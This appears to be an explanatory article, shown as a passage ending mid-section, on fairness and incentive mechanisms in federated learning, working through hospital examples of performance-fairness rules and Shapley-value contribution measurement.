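# Fairness and incentives in federated learning: contracts, contribution-based rewards and why few mechanisms secure both

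## What federated learning is and why its participants need a reason to contribute

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without any of them handing over the raw data. Hospitals, for example, can train a shared model while each keeps its own scans. The parties exchange only the model's weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions match the examples. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name. The team, at Google, wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones but thought such data too private to collect. They called the participants clients and the coordinating computer the server.

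Hospitals, banks and drug companies later adopted the method because privacy law, confidentiality or rivalry keeps them from pooling their records. Their collaboration raises an economic problem as well as a technical one, because each institution pays for its own data, staff and computers, benefits from the others' data, and decides how much to contribute. Some researchers study how participants should share the benefits of the joint model, while others study how to keep them from contributing less than they could.

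### One round of training

The usual starting point is still federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed. Training runs in rounds of four steps each.

1. The server chooses the clients that will take part and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains that model on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, measures the model's error on them, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to the next batch, passing through its data one or more times.
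3. Each client sends its changed weights back to the server.
4. The server averages the returned models, counting each client in proportion to the number of examples it trained on. The average becomes the new model, and the next round starts from it.

The new model is the sum over clients k of (n_k / n) × w_k, where w_k is the model that client k returns, n_k is its number of examples and n is the total across clients. If three hospitals train on 600, 300 and 100 scans, their models get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Models are weighted this way because the goal is to minimize the average error over all the examples, whichever client holds them.

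When McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition neural networks from different random starting points and averaged them, the combined model performed badly. When both networks began from the same starting point, the average had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging starts every client from the same model in each round, as in the second case. It needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronised gradient descent, in which clients do much less work between exchanges.

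A server does not have to weight clients by size. Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, trained a model across six German university hospitals and gave all six the same weight to serve every site's objective equally. In the example above, equal weights would raise the smallest hospital's share of the average from a tenth to a third. Weighting by size also has a practical weakness, because the server has no access to the data and depends on each client to report its number of examples.

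### Institutions and phones

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-device from cross-silo federations. Cross-device federations consist of up to ten billion phones or sensors. Each phone will probably take part in a training task only once, the server cannot address it individually, and 5% or more of the phones in a round are likely to drop out. Google's mobile keyboard is the best-known case. Cross-silo federations typically consist of 2 to 100 organisations, which are almost always available, have known identities and take part in round after round.

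The problem of fairness and incentives is most acute in cross-silo federations. A server that deals with a dozen hospitals depends on each of them far more than a keyboard company depends on any one phone. The members may also be competitors, and Avent and colleagues note that a firm may hesitate to contribute if a rival that contributes less will receive the same final model. With so few members, the server can sign contracts with them, record what each has sent, bill them and expel them.

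Clients also differ from one another, which researchers call heterogeneity. Some hold far more data than others, and they may see different mixes of cases or scan the same disease with different machines. Two radiologists can also label identical images differently because they draw the edge of a lesion in different places. The six German hospitals differed in most of these ways. Their CT scanners came from four manufacturers, and the average volume of a voxel (the smallest unit of a three-dimensional scan) ranged from 0.15 to 4.84 cubic millimetres. Three of the hospitals outlined the diseased areas by hand, while the other three corrected outlines that a program had drafted, and the two groups' labels differed visibly. Costs vary too, since a teaching hospital with radiologists to spare can label a scan more cheaply than a small clinic.

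### What a hospital spends and what it gains

Federations of real hospitals are rarer than the volume of research suggests. Peltonen and Chomutare (2026), in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, cite a review of 612 healthcare studies, only 5.2% of which involved real clinical applications. The German project, one of the better documented, belongs to RACOON, a radiology network of all 38 German university hospitals. Its six participants trained a model to outline three kinds of lung damage on CT scans.

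The first expense was labelling, in which radiological readers at each site marked the damage voxel by voxel under the supervision of board-certified radiologists. Each hospital also needed a server, disk space and computing time, and machines at the faster sites stood idle while slower sites finished a round. Staff spent time on contracts, data specifications, network permissions and long video calls to find out why a run had crashed (nightly backups were one cause).

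Peltonen and Chomutare spent three years building a network of nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries. They report that configuring firewalls alone took weeks, and that most of the budget has to go to coordination, governance and helping doctors, lawyers and programmers understand one another.

Finally, participants risk exposing their data even though it stays with them, because the weights a client sends back contain information about the data it trained on. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model, where an update can reveal exactly which words a user typed. For a hospital, the corresponding danger is that an attacker could use the model to work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training set.

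Some of these costs, most clearly labelling, grow with every scan a hospital contributes. Others, such as contracts and firewalls, are closer to a fixed cost of joining. Economic models of federated learning often include only the first kind. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026), for instance, gives each client a constant cost per example. If Peltonen and Chomutare are right about where the money goes, such models are more useful for predicting how much a member will contribute than whether it will join.

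In return, a hospital gets a better model. In the largest demonstration, *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (2022), Pati, Baid and colleagues trained a model to outline brain tumours using scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites. They scored it by the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 (no overlap between the model's outline and the expert's) to 1 (an exact match). On the part of the tumour that surgeons remove, it scored 33% higher than the starting model, which was trained on 231 public cases.

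That is a large gain, but the baseline is weak for a big hospital, which could train its own model. When Pati and colleagues compared the shared model with the combined predictions of models from the four largest sites, its lead was not statistically significant. An interim model trained on 2,471 patients was far better than the starting model on scans from outside hospitals, but increasing the number of patients to 6,314 made no further significant difference.

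The German results were similar. The federated models ranked above those that hospitals trained alone, and the sites with the poorest models of their own gained most. Adding sites sometimes made the shared model worse, which Bujotzek and colleagues attribute to the added heterogeneity. So the hospital with the best data may well gain the least from joining, even though it is the one the others most want to join.

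### A good that members share

Economists call a good public if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from using it. A trained model has the first property, since copying it costs almost nothing. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022) sets out the standard argument. Once data exist, society does best, privacy aside, if everyone may use them. But if everyone expects free use, each party would rather let others produce the data, and production may collapse. Even willing contributors give less when they suspect others of free-riding, meaning that they benefit while contributing little or nothing.

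Researchers disagree about whether anyone can be excluded from the shared model. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) describes it as a good from which nobody can be excluded, and *Alliance Makes Difference?* (2022) likewise treats a federation of organisations as a public goods game. Alkarmi and colleagues instead assume that parties outside the federation get nothing from its data. Their assumption seems closer to the truth for hospitals because, as Avent and colleagues observe, cross-silo groups often release the final model only to participants.

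The German experiments allow a rough estimate of how much a hospital would lose by being excluded. For the three hospitals that labelled by hand, Bujotzek and colleagues tested how well a hospital could do with a model trained only by the other two. That model alone scored 0.42 on the Dice coefficient. Combined with a model the hospital trained on its own scans, it scored 0.46. Full participation, with the same combining step, gave 0.47. The test sets were small and the confidence intervals overlap, so the last two scores are effectively equal. A hospital that could obtain the others' model without joining would avoid the legal work, the exposure and the crashed runs, and lose almost no accuracy.

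Shutting outsiders out removes that option, but it does little about a hospital that joins and then contributes a token amount or only pretends to train. For example, a free-rider can return the model it has just received, or add a little random noise to it first so that it looks trained (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025, *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*).

### The vocabulary of incentives

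Economists study such situations as games, in which each participant's result also depends on what the others do. A mechanism is a rule, announced beforehand, that sets what each participant receives for each combination of contributions. Alkarmi and colleagues define a client's utility as the model's value to the client, minus the cost of its contribution, plus any payment it receives (a negative payment is a fee).

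For example, in a simple case of their formula, four identical hospitals share a model. If they label S hundred scans in total, the model is worth 1 − 1/(S + 1) to each hospital. Labeling each hundred scans costs the hospital that does it 0.04 on the same scale. There are no payments yet. A hospital on its own would label 400 scans, get a model worth 0.80, spend 0.16 and be left with 0.64.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. If each of the four hospitals labels 100 scans, they are in equilibrium, because none can do better by labelling more or fewer while the others still label 100. Each gets a payoff of 0.76, which is more than it would get working alone. But together they label only 400 scans, the same number that one hospital would label by itself.

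The *social optimum* is the set of contributions that makes total benefit minus total cost as large as possible. Here it is 900 scans, or 225 from each hospital, which leaves each with a net benefit of 0.81. This total is higher than the hospitals would choose separately because an extra scan improves the model for all four, while the hospital that labels it counts only its own share of the improvement. The optimum is unstable because a hospital that expects the other three to label 225 scans each does best by labelling none, which would leave it with 0.87. Expelling members that give nothing hardly helps, because a hospital that labelled ten scans would still have 0.87 after rounding.

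The example leaves out the effect of size-weighted averaging. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) models a game in which clients choose how many examples to train on, and a client's weight in the average is its share of the total. When hospitals have different patients, one that trains on fewer examples therefore also loses some influence over the model.

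*Individual rationality* means that no participant is worse off for joining than under its outside option, so the test depends on how that option is defined. In their survey *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning*, Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) require only that utility not be negative, which assumes that a hospital that stayed out would have nothing. Alkarmi and colleagues define the outside option as the best result the hospital could reach by training alone. A rule that left one of the four hospitals with 0.50 would pass the first test and fail the second, since the hospital can get 0.64 by itself. The stricter test is the realistic one for an institution that already has data and computers.

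*Budget balance* means that payments among the participants sum to zero, so the server neither subsidises the federation nor profits from it. If one hospital receives €30,000 for extra labelling, the others pay €30,000 between them. Tu and colleagues use the term for a looser condition, that total payments stay within a budget. A server spending a research grant could meet this condition without collecting anything from the members.

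*Incentive compatibility* means that each participant does best by truthfully reporting information the server cannot observe or, where the server offers a menu of contracts, by choosing the one meant for it. If labelling a scan costs a hospital €40, the hospital should gain nothing by telling the server it costs €60.

Working federations have so far relied on simpler inducements. Bujotzek and colleagues recommend that organisers offer sites a better model, scientific credit and visibility, and that they assess each site's data, quality and equipment. The organisers then have to decide who deserves what, such as whether 500 routine scans count for more than 50 of a rare disease, and whether a hospital should get less because its patients resemble everyone else's. They also have to consider how participants will respond to the rules they announce. If a network gives credit by the number of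 scans, some hospitals will probably label more of them, some will label them in a hurry, and one may report scans it never used.

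## Fairness as similar performance for every client

Hospitals that share one model have to decide whose patients it should fit best. Federated averaging gives the largest hospitals the most weight, so a small hospital with unusual patients may get a model that works badly for them. Many researchers call a federation fair if the shared model works about equally well for all clients, which they term performance fairness. Others hold that clients who contribute more should receive more, which they term contribution fairness.

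A model can perform "about equally well" for every client in several senses, and each leads to a different way of training. All of them use each client's loss, which measures the model's error on that client's data.

### An example with three hospitals

Suppose a large hospital has 800 labelled scans, and a small hospital and an atypical hospital have 100 each. The large and small hospitals see the same kind of patients. The atypical hospital sees a different kind, and its scans are noisier, so even the model that suits it best makes more errors there.

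For simplicity, the shared model has a single setting t, which runs from 0 (best for the large and small hospitals) to 1 (best for the atypical one). The loss is 0.10 + 0.4t² at the large and small hospitals and 0.30 + 0.4(1 − t)² at the atypical one. If each hospital trained a model only on its own scans, the loss would be 0.14 at the large hospital, 0.30 at the small one and 0.50 at the atypical one.

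Federated averaging minimizes the average loss over all 1,000 scans. The atypical hospital holds a tenth of them, so t is 0.10. The loss is then 0.10 at the first two hospitals and 0.62 at the atypical one, which would do better training alone. If the server weights the hospitals equally, t becomes 0.33, and the loss rises to 0.14 at the first two hospitals and falls to 0.48 at the atypical one.

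### Protecting the client with the highest loss

The oldest remedy is to choose the model that minimizes the highest loss of any client, max f_i, where f_i is the loss of client i. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, reasoned that nobody knows in advance which mix of clients' data a model will be used on, so they trained it for the worst possible mix, which consists entirely of data from the client with the highest loss.

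The server alternates between improving the model under the current client weights and shifting weight towards the clients with the highest loss. In the example, training ends at t = 0.75, where all three hospitals have a loss of about 0.33.

Mohri and colleagues use a two-client example to prove that averaging can serve one client poorly, and the same example shows that minimizing the worst loss can harm the other. The first client's cases all belong to class 1. The second's are split evenly between class 0 and class 1, with nothing to tell them apart. Averaging produces a model that gives class 1 a probability of 3/4, which leaves the second client with a loss of 0.84. Minimizing the worst loss moves the probability to 1/2 and cuts that loss to 0.69, but it raises the first client's loss from 0.29 to 0.69. The first client's loss rises by nearly three times as much as the second's falls,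 even though no model could predict the second client's cases better than chance.

The method is also unreliable when the worst-off client has little data, because the server then fits the model to a few examples that may not be representative. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that the guarantee for new data depends on the number of examples at the smallest client.

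*Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) introduced a softer version, borrowing an idea from how wireless networks share capacity. The method minimizes the sum over clients of p_i × f_i^(q+1) / (q+1), where p_i is the client's usual weight and the organiser chooses q, which is zero or more. In effect, each client's weight becomes proportional to p_i × f_i^q. If two clients would otherwise count equally and have losses of 0.1 and 0.4, the second gets 4 times the weight of the first when q is 1, and 1,024 times when q is 5. Setting q to zero gives federated averaging, and a very large q approaches the worst-case method. In the example, with each hospital counted once, q = 1 gives t = 0.50 and q = 5 gives t = 0.65.

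### A bargain between clients

It is hard to say what kind of balance a given q represents. Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2022) pointed this out in *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* and proposed a rule that is easier to interpret. They turn each client's loss f_i into a utility, u_i = M − f_i, where M is a constant larger than the losses. A model is proportionally fair if no other model would give the clients an average percentage gain in utility. So if a change would raise one client's utility by 2% and lower another's by 1%, and the two count equally, the server should make the change.

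When the set of achievable utilities is convex, this is the same as John Nash's 1950 solution for bargaining between two parties, which maximizes the product of their utilities. The training objective is therefore to maximize the sum of p_i × log(M − f_i). Each client's weight becomes proportional to p_i / (M − f_i), so it rises steeply as the client's loss approaches M. This protects clients from very bad results but makes training unstable near M, and the logarithm is undefined if a loss exceeds M.

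The bargain also depends on M. In the example, the highest loss for any hospital under any setting is 0.70. The bargain gives t = 0.47 when M = 0.70 and t = 0.42 when M = 1.

### Comparing the shared model with the one a client could train alone

Hospitals with difficult data cause a problem for any rule that compares raw losses. If all clients must have the same loss, no client's loss can be lower than the lowest achievable for the client with the hardest data. In the example, the large hospital's loss would be at least 0.30, although it could reach 0.14 on its own.

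Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, compare each client with itself instead. A client's loss gap is its loss under the shared model minus the lowest loss it could reach with its own data, and a model is fair if the gaps are similar. A negative gap means that the client gains from the federation. Their algorithm, EAGLE, minimizes

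(1/K) Σ_k [ L_k + (λ/(K − 1)) Σ_j (r_k − r_j)² ],

where K is the number of clients, L_k is the loss of client k, r_k is its gap, and the inner sum runs over the other clients j. The organiser sets λ. At zero only the average loss counts, and larger values penalise differences between gaps more heavily.

The server enforces this by changing each client's weight once per round. Each client measures its gap, r_k, on the model it has just received and reports it to the server. The server then sets the client's weight for the next round to 1 + (4λ/(K − 1)) × Σ_j (r_k − r_j), and the client multiplies each training step by this weight. Clients that lag behind the others get weights above 1, while those that are ahead get weights below 1. If a client's weight turns negative, its own training increases its loss.

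In the example, if λ is very large, t settles at 0.40, with gaps of +0.02 for the large hospital, −0.14 for the small one and −0.06 for the atypical one. The small hospital gains most because its own model is so poor. At t = 0.40 its weight is 1 − 0.48λ, which is negative once λ passes about 2.1. Making the small hospital worse off would help nobody, but it would shrink the differences.

Erraji and colleagues compared EAGLE with federated averaging, the worst-case method and q-fair learning. In one test, three clients, each with 100 data points, trained a linear classifier. One client's two classes were easy to separate, and the other two clients' classes overlapped heavily. The worst-case and q-fair methods concentrated on the two clients with overlapping classes and harmed the third, while all three benefited under EAGLE.

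Their results on images are weaker. They divided EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, very unevenly among ten clients. With λ = 1, the largest gap was 0.073, compared with 0.106 for federated averaging and 0.152 for the worst-case method, and accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 68.7%. But the largest gap varied by more than 0.1 between runs, so the improvement is within the noise. The variance of the gaps fell more clearly, from 0.033 to 0.020.

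On DirtyMNIST, where five clients held different shares of ambiguous digits, no value of λ both reduced the variance of the gaps and improved the position of the worst-off client compared with federated averaging. Setting λ = 3 cut the variance from 0.081 to 0.005, but every client did worse than it would have done alone, and accuracy dropped from 88.9% to 81.8%. The team calls this levelling down and warns that λ needs careful tuning. The method also needs a reliable estimate of what each client could achieve alone, which is hardest to obtain for clients with little data.

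### Which groups of clients could object

Another approach borrows from the theory of coalitions and treats a model as fair if no group of clients has good grounds to reject it for another. *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise. Out of n clients, a group S can block a model θ if some other model θ′ satisfies (|S|/n) × u_i(θ′) ≥ u_i(θ) for every member i, with strict inequality for at least one, where u_i is client i's utility. A model that no group can block is core-stable.

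Because of the factor |S|/n, a smaller group needs a larger gain to object. A third of the clients can object only if another model would at least triple each one's utility. A single client can object if it gets less than 1/n of the best utility it could have. All the clients together can object if another model would be better for at least one of them and worse for none.

Maximizing the product of utilities gives a core-stable model, provided that each utility is a concave function of the model's weights. If θ is the maximizing model, the ratios u_i(θ′)/u_i(θ) add up to at most n for every other model θ′. If a group S could block θ, each member's ratio would be at least n/|S| and at least one would be larger, so the group's ratios alone would add up to more than n.

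Ray Chaudhury and colleagues argue that such a model is less vulnerable to a client with bad data. Suppose one model gives three clients losses of 1, 1 and 1,000, and another gives them 10, 10 and 900. The second model has the lower average and the lower maximum, so both averaging and the worst-case method would select it. Yet it multiplies two clients' losses by ten to cut the third's by a tenth. In a 2022 test with three clients, the team blurred two clients' images with random noise. Their algorithm raised the noisiest client's utility from 1.42 to 1.95 and lowered the others' by less than 1% each.

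In the hospital example, core stability rules out only extreme values of t. With M = 0.70, every t between about 0.18 and 0.71 is core-stable. This range excludes federated averaging (0.10), which the atypical hospital could block, and the worst-case method (0.75), which the large and small hospitals could block together. With M = 1, every t up to about 0.87 is core-stable, so both models would be core-stable.

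Neural networks do not satisfy the concavity condition, so for them the guarantee covers only models close to the chosen one. In *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, Ray Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024) explain why it cannot extend much further. If two clients benefit only from models at opposite ends of the range, every model leaves at least one of them with nothing, so no rule can promise each client even a small fraction of its best result. They also describe a case in which nine of ten clients want the same thing, and meeting the last client's demand leaves the other nine with 10% of what they could have had.

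Their solution uses only each client's ranking of the models. A group with a given share of the clients may veto the same share of the models. A model belongs to the *proportional veto core* if no group T of the n clients unanimously prefers more than a fraction 1 − |T|/n (plus a small tolerance) of all models to it. Such a model always exists under very mild conditions, because each client in turn can strike out the models it likes least, slightly less than 1/n of the total, and some models will remain. In the example, the large and small hospitals want t as low as possible and together veto the top two thirds of the range. The atypical hospital vetoes the bottom third, leaving only t = 0.33.

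A neural network has too many possible parameter settings for clients to rank, and nearly all of them are useless, so a high rank would mean little. The 2024 algorithm therefore starts from the result of federated averaging and has each client sample models in the direction that improves its own results. The clients then take turns eliminating their least preferred candidates, and the server picks the remaining model with the highest total utility.

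In a test with 100 clients holding images rotated by different angles, the algorithm's final model ranked above 85% of the candidate models for the client that ranked it lowest, compared with 79% for federated averaging. Total utility was almost the same for both. The algorithm had generated nearly all the candidates, so the comparison favoured it.

### The models that the rules select

The table collects the results for the three hospitals. Apart from federated averaging, every rule counts each hospital once.

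| Rule | t | Loss at the large and small hospitals | Loss at the atypical hospital | Who would do better alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.62 | Atypical |
| Average over hospitals | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.48 | Large, by 0.004 |
| Proportional veto core | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.48 | Large, by 0.004 |
| Loss-gap parity (very large λ) | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.44 | Large |
| Nash bargaining (M = 0.70) | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.41 | Large |
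| q-fair learning (q = 1) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Large |
| Worst-case loss | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Large and small |

Compared with federated averaging, the worst-case method roughly halves the atypical hospital's loss but triples the large hospital's. Every rule leaves at least one hospital worse off than it would be alone, although the model at t = 0.30 avoids this. It gives the large hospital a loss of 0.136 and the atypical one 0.496, both slightly lower than they could reach alone.

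### Error in proportion to data

Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, ask how unequal the results become when nobody corrects for inequality. Under their egalitarian fairness standard, no client's error may be more than λ times another's (this λ is unrelated to EAGLE's). Under their proportional fairness standard, error should be inversely proportional to the amount of data, so a client with eight times as many scans as another has an eighth of the error. The ratio would be the same if all the clients trained alone.

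They use a simple task, in which each client tries to estimate an average from noisy samples, and they can therefore calculate the errors exactly. Client j holds n_j of the N samples in the federation. With size-weighted averaging, its expected squared error is

μ/N + σ² × [ Σ n_i² + (Σ n_i)² ] / N²,

where both sums run over the other clients, μ is the noise in a single sample and σ² measures how much the clients' true averages differ. The first term shrinks as the federation grows. The second is the price of using other people's data, and it weighs most on clients with a small share.

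For hospitals with 800, 100 and 100 scans, with μ = 600 and σ² = 1, the large hospital's error in the federation is 0.66 and each small hospital's is 2.06. Alone, the large hospital would have an error of 0.75 and each small one 6. In the federation, the small hospitals' error is about three times the large one's, less than the factor of eight that proportionality implies. If the noise μ is only 200, the large hospital has an error of 0.26 in the federation and 0.25 alone, so it would leave.

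Donahue and Kleinberg prove that this pattern always holds in their setting. If small clients do worse than proportionality implies, at least one member could do better by leaving. So in any federation that all its members want to join, small clients benefit more per scan than large ones, even without a fairness rule. The proof covers estimating averages and, with enough data, linear regression, but not neural networks.

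### Keeping clients from leaving

A federation can also aim for a model that no client has reason to reject. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a client takes part in a round only if the shared model beats the client's own model on its held-out data. The proposed method, FedUCA, pays no clients and changes only how much weight each one gets in the average.

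1. The server sends each client the shared model and the weight that the client had in it.
2. The client removes its own contribution, mixes it back in at various weights between 0 and 1, and measures how accurate each mixture is on its test data. It then fits a curve to the results. Accuracy usually peaks somewhere in between, because with too little weight the model ignores the client's patients, and with too much it loses what the others have learned.
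3. The client sends the server this curve and the lowest accuracy it will accept.
4. The server looks for weights that bring every client above its minimum. Where this is impossible, it makes the shortfalls as small as it can.

If no client would accept the result, the server picks a client at random and gives it enough weight to stay, so the next round has at least one participant. The server keeps using the last update from each client that sits out.

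In the fourth step, the server considers several sets of weights, draws a probability for each, and requires each client's average accuracy across the sets to exceed that client's minimum. Because the curves are concave, accuracy at the averaged weights is at least as high as this average, so the averaged weights are themselves a fixed set that meets every minimum. Mixing several sets can therefore add a margin of safety, but it cannot satisfy a group of clients that no fixed set could. Yashwanth and colleagues nevertheless present it as a way to satisfy clients whom a fixed set of weights would lose.

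The team reports that FedUCA kept more clients in the federation and produced a better shared model on standard datasets. Two assumptions limit what these results mean for hospitals. The method assumes that clients report their minimum honestly, although a client that overstates it may get more weight. It also ignores the effort and expense of taking part, so a hospital that gains half a point of accuracy counts as satisfied even if it spent months on contracts and labelling.

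Satisfying every client does not make their gains equal either. At t = 0.30 in the example, all three hospitals would stay, but the small one's loss falls by 0.16 while the other two hospitals' losses fall by 0.004 each.

### Should a client that gave little get as much?

None of the rules that equalise losses or gaps depends on what a client contributed. The atypical hospital supplied a tenth of the scans, yet the worst-case method moves t from 0.10 to 0.75 to help it, which makes the model worse for a hospital that supplied 80%. If the atypical hospital's loss is high because its staff label scans in a hurry, the rule rewards it for poor labelling. A client that contributes almost nothing can get the same protection. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, warn that treating all clients equally, whatever they contribute, makes it harder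 for a federation to attract good ones.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on why the client contributed little. Donahue and Kleinberg describe two hospitals, one with less data than the other. If the hospital with less data is smaller and poorer, the federation might reasonably try to make up for that by aiming for equal error. If it had the same resources but made less effort, the federation might reasonably reward the other hospital.

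In a public health network, the first case often applies. Patients do not choose their local hospital for its data collection, and a health ministry that pays for labelling does so to improve care everywhere, including where data are scarce. The ministry can also reimburse the large hospital for its costs, so that the hospital is not working for free. The objection is much stronger for a consortium of competing banks, which has no such common purpose.

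The reply has two weaknesses. A server that sees 100 scans cannot tell whether they come from a poor hospital or a lazy one, and a worthy purpose does not stop the large hospital from leaving. Gao, Wang and colleagues address the second point in *Does Egalitarian Fairness Lead to Instability?* They accept that equal performance may disadvantage clients with a lot of data, who may then leave for another coalition, but they reject the view that this must happen. They work out how equal performance can be without breaking up the federation if clients care to some extent about one another. That assumption may fit university hospitals under one ministry better than drug companies.

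One compromise is to weight clients' claims differently. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues' 2022 paper includes a weighted form of core stability, in which a group's power to object depends on its share of the total weight. They suggest dataset size as one possible weight. In the example with M = 0.70, this weighting narrows the acceptable range of t from 0.18–0.71 to about 0.05–0.39. The atypical hospital keeps some protection but can no longer pull the model most of the way towards its own patients.

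### Fairness to hospitals and fairness to patients

A model can be equally accurate at every hospital and still be less accurate for some groups of patients. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 90% of patients belong to a majority group and 10% to a minority, and that the model errs in 5% of majority cases and 25% of minority cases. The error rate is 7% at both hospitals, so the model passes any test of equal performance between clients. *Group fairness*, the requirement that a model not disadvantage people by characteristics such as race, sex or age, therefore has to be measured separately.

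Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, reviewed 121 papers on fairness and bias in federated learning and found that many did not specify whom fairness was meant to protect. When the client is a hospital, its patients bear the consequences of errors, and the doctors who rely on the model also have a stake. Treating fairness as a matter between a server and its clients leaves out both groups. Taik and colleagues also object that researchers often confuse protecting the system, for instance by keeping clients from leaving, with protecting the people it affects.

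They also criticise the experiments, noting that fewer than 10% of the papers tested their methods on data from the field they were about. Healthcare was the most common reason given for wanting equal performance across clients, but only five papers on that kind of fairness used data from a specific field. Most researchers divided standard image collections among invented clients and simulated disadvantage by rotating pictures or leaving out classes. The experiments with EAGLE and the proportional veto core did the same, so they show that the algorithms can equalise what they aim to equalise, but give little evidence of how they would work in hospitals.

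Some of the methods can also be used for fairness between patient groups. Mohri and colleagues note that the groups in their worst-case objective need not be clients, so a federation could instead minimize the highest loss among patient groups. Mukhtiar and colleagues describe FairFed, in which each client measures how differently the model treats demographic groups in its own data. The server then gives more weight to clients whose local figures are close to the figure for the whole federation.

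Both approaches need information that the server usually lacks, since hospitals don't share patients' characteristics and a small hospital may have only a handful of patients from a given minority. Defences against sabotage can add to the harm. Taik and colleagues cite work in which such defences wrongly flagged clients with under-represented data as attackers, which could exclude the hospitals whose patients the model has the least data on.

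## Fairness as reward for contribution, and how contribution is measured

Competing banks have little reason to give every member an equally good model. They are more likely to accept contribution fairness, also called collaborative fairness, which rewards clients for what they add. Xu and Lyu (2021), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, note that a large bank may refuse to join smaller ones because it fears unfair compensation. Researchers who have paid for costly clinical trials may also not want to give rivals the full result. The reward can be money, a share of revenue or a better version of the model, but the federation must first measure each client's contribution.

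The number of training examples is the easiest measure of contribution, but a big dataset may contain little that the other clients lack. Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem*, simulated a cloud provider, an online shop, a university and a bank training a shared model to detect network attacks. Paying by data volume would give the cloud provider 48% of the proceeds, largely for redundant records. The shop would get much less, although its smaller dataset was good enough to train a strong model on its own.

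Most researchers therefore measure contribution by its effect on the model. They define a *value function* v(S) as the quality of the model that a group of clients S could train together, usually measured by its accuracy on a test set. A client's contribution depends on how v changes when the client joins or leaves the group.

### Three hospitals and three ways to divide the credit

Suppose hospitals A, B and C improve a public model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each possible group would add.

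| Group | Gain over the public model |
|---|---|
| A | 20 |
| B | 20 |
| C | 10 |
| A and B | 24 |
| A and C | 32 |
| B and C | 32 |
| A, B and C | 36 |

A and B see similar patients, so their data overlap. Each gains 20 points alone, but together they gain only 24. C has different patients. It gains only 10 points alone, but it adds 12 when it joins A, B or both.

To divide a prize in proportion to contribution, the hospitals need to split the 36 points. They could use standalone value, which is what each could achieve alone. The standalone values of A, B and C are 20, 20 and 10. Scaled to total 36, they give 14.4, 14.4 and 7.2. The hospitals could instead use *leave-one-out value*, which is the accuracy the full federation would lose if a hospital left. These values are 4, 4 and 12 points, which scale to 7.2, 7.2 and 21.6. A third rule, the Shapley value, gives 12.33, 12.33 and 11.33.

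| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone value | 14.4 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| Leave-one-out value | 7.2 | 7.2 | 21.6 |
| Shapley value | 12.33 | 12.33 | 11.33 |

The rules give different results because A and B overlap. Standalone value treats each hospital as if it joined first, and leave-one-out value treats each as if it joined last. The two values are close for C (10 points and 12) but far apart for A and B (20 and 4), because A and B could each supply 16 of the other's 20 points. Standalone value credits both hospitals with those 16 points, and leave-one-out value credits neither.

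Guo, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Fair Contribution Measurement Method for Federated Learning* that leave-one-out value can be misleading when several clients hold the same valuable data. Removing any one of them barely reduces the gain, so all of them look worthless. Yet if clients A and B both left, the gain would fall from 36 points to 10.

### The Shapley value and its axioms

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, is a client's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the clients could join, so it doesn't depend on choosing one order. With three hospitals, the average covers six orders.

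| Order of joining | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 22 | 4 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 22 | 10 |
| Average | 12.33 | 12.33 | 11.33 |

For n clients, the Shapley value of client i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of clients in the group. The second bracket is what client i adds to the group. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. For A, the formula gives 1/3 × 20 + 1/6 × 4 + 1/6 × 22 + 1/3 × 4 = 12.33.

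No other rule satisfies all four of the following axioms.

*Efficiency* means that the scores add up to the value of the full federation. The three Shapley values add up to 36. The unscaled standalone values add up to 50 and the leave-one-out values to 20, so both needed scaling.

*Symmetry* means that two clients who add the same amount to every group get the same score, as A and B do.

The *null player* axiom requires a score of zero for any client that adds no value to any group, so a free-rider whose updates left every group's accuracy unchanged would get no credit.

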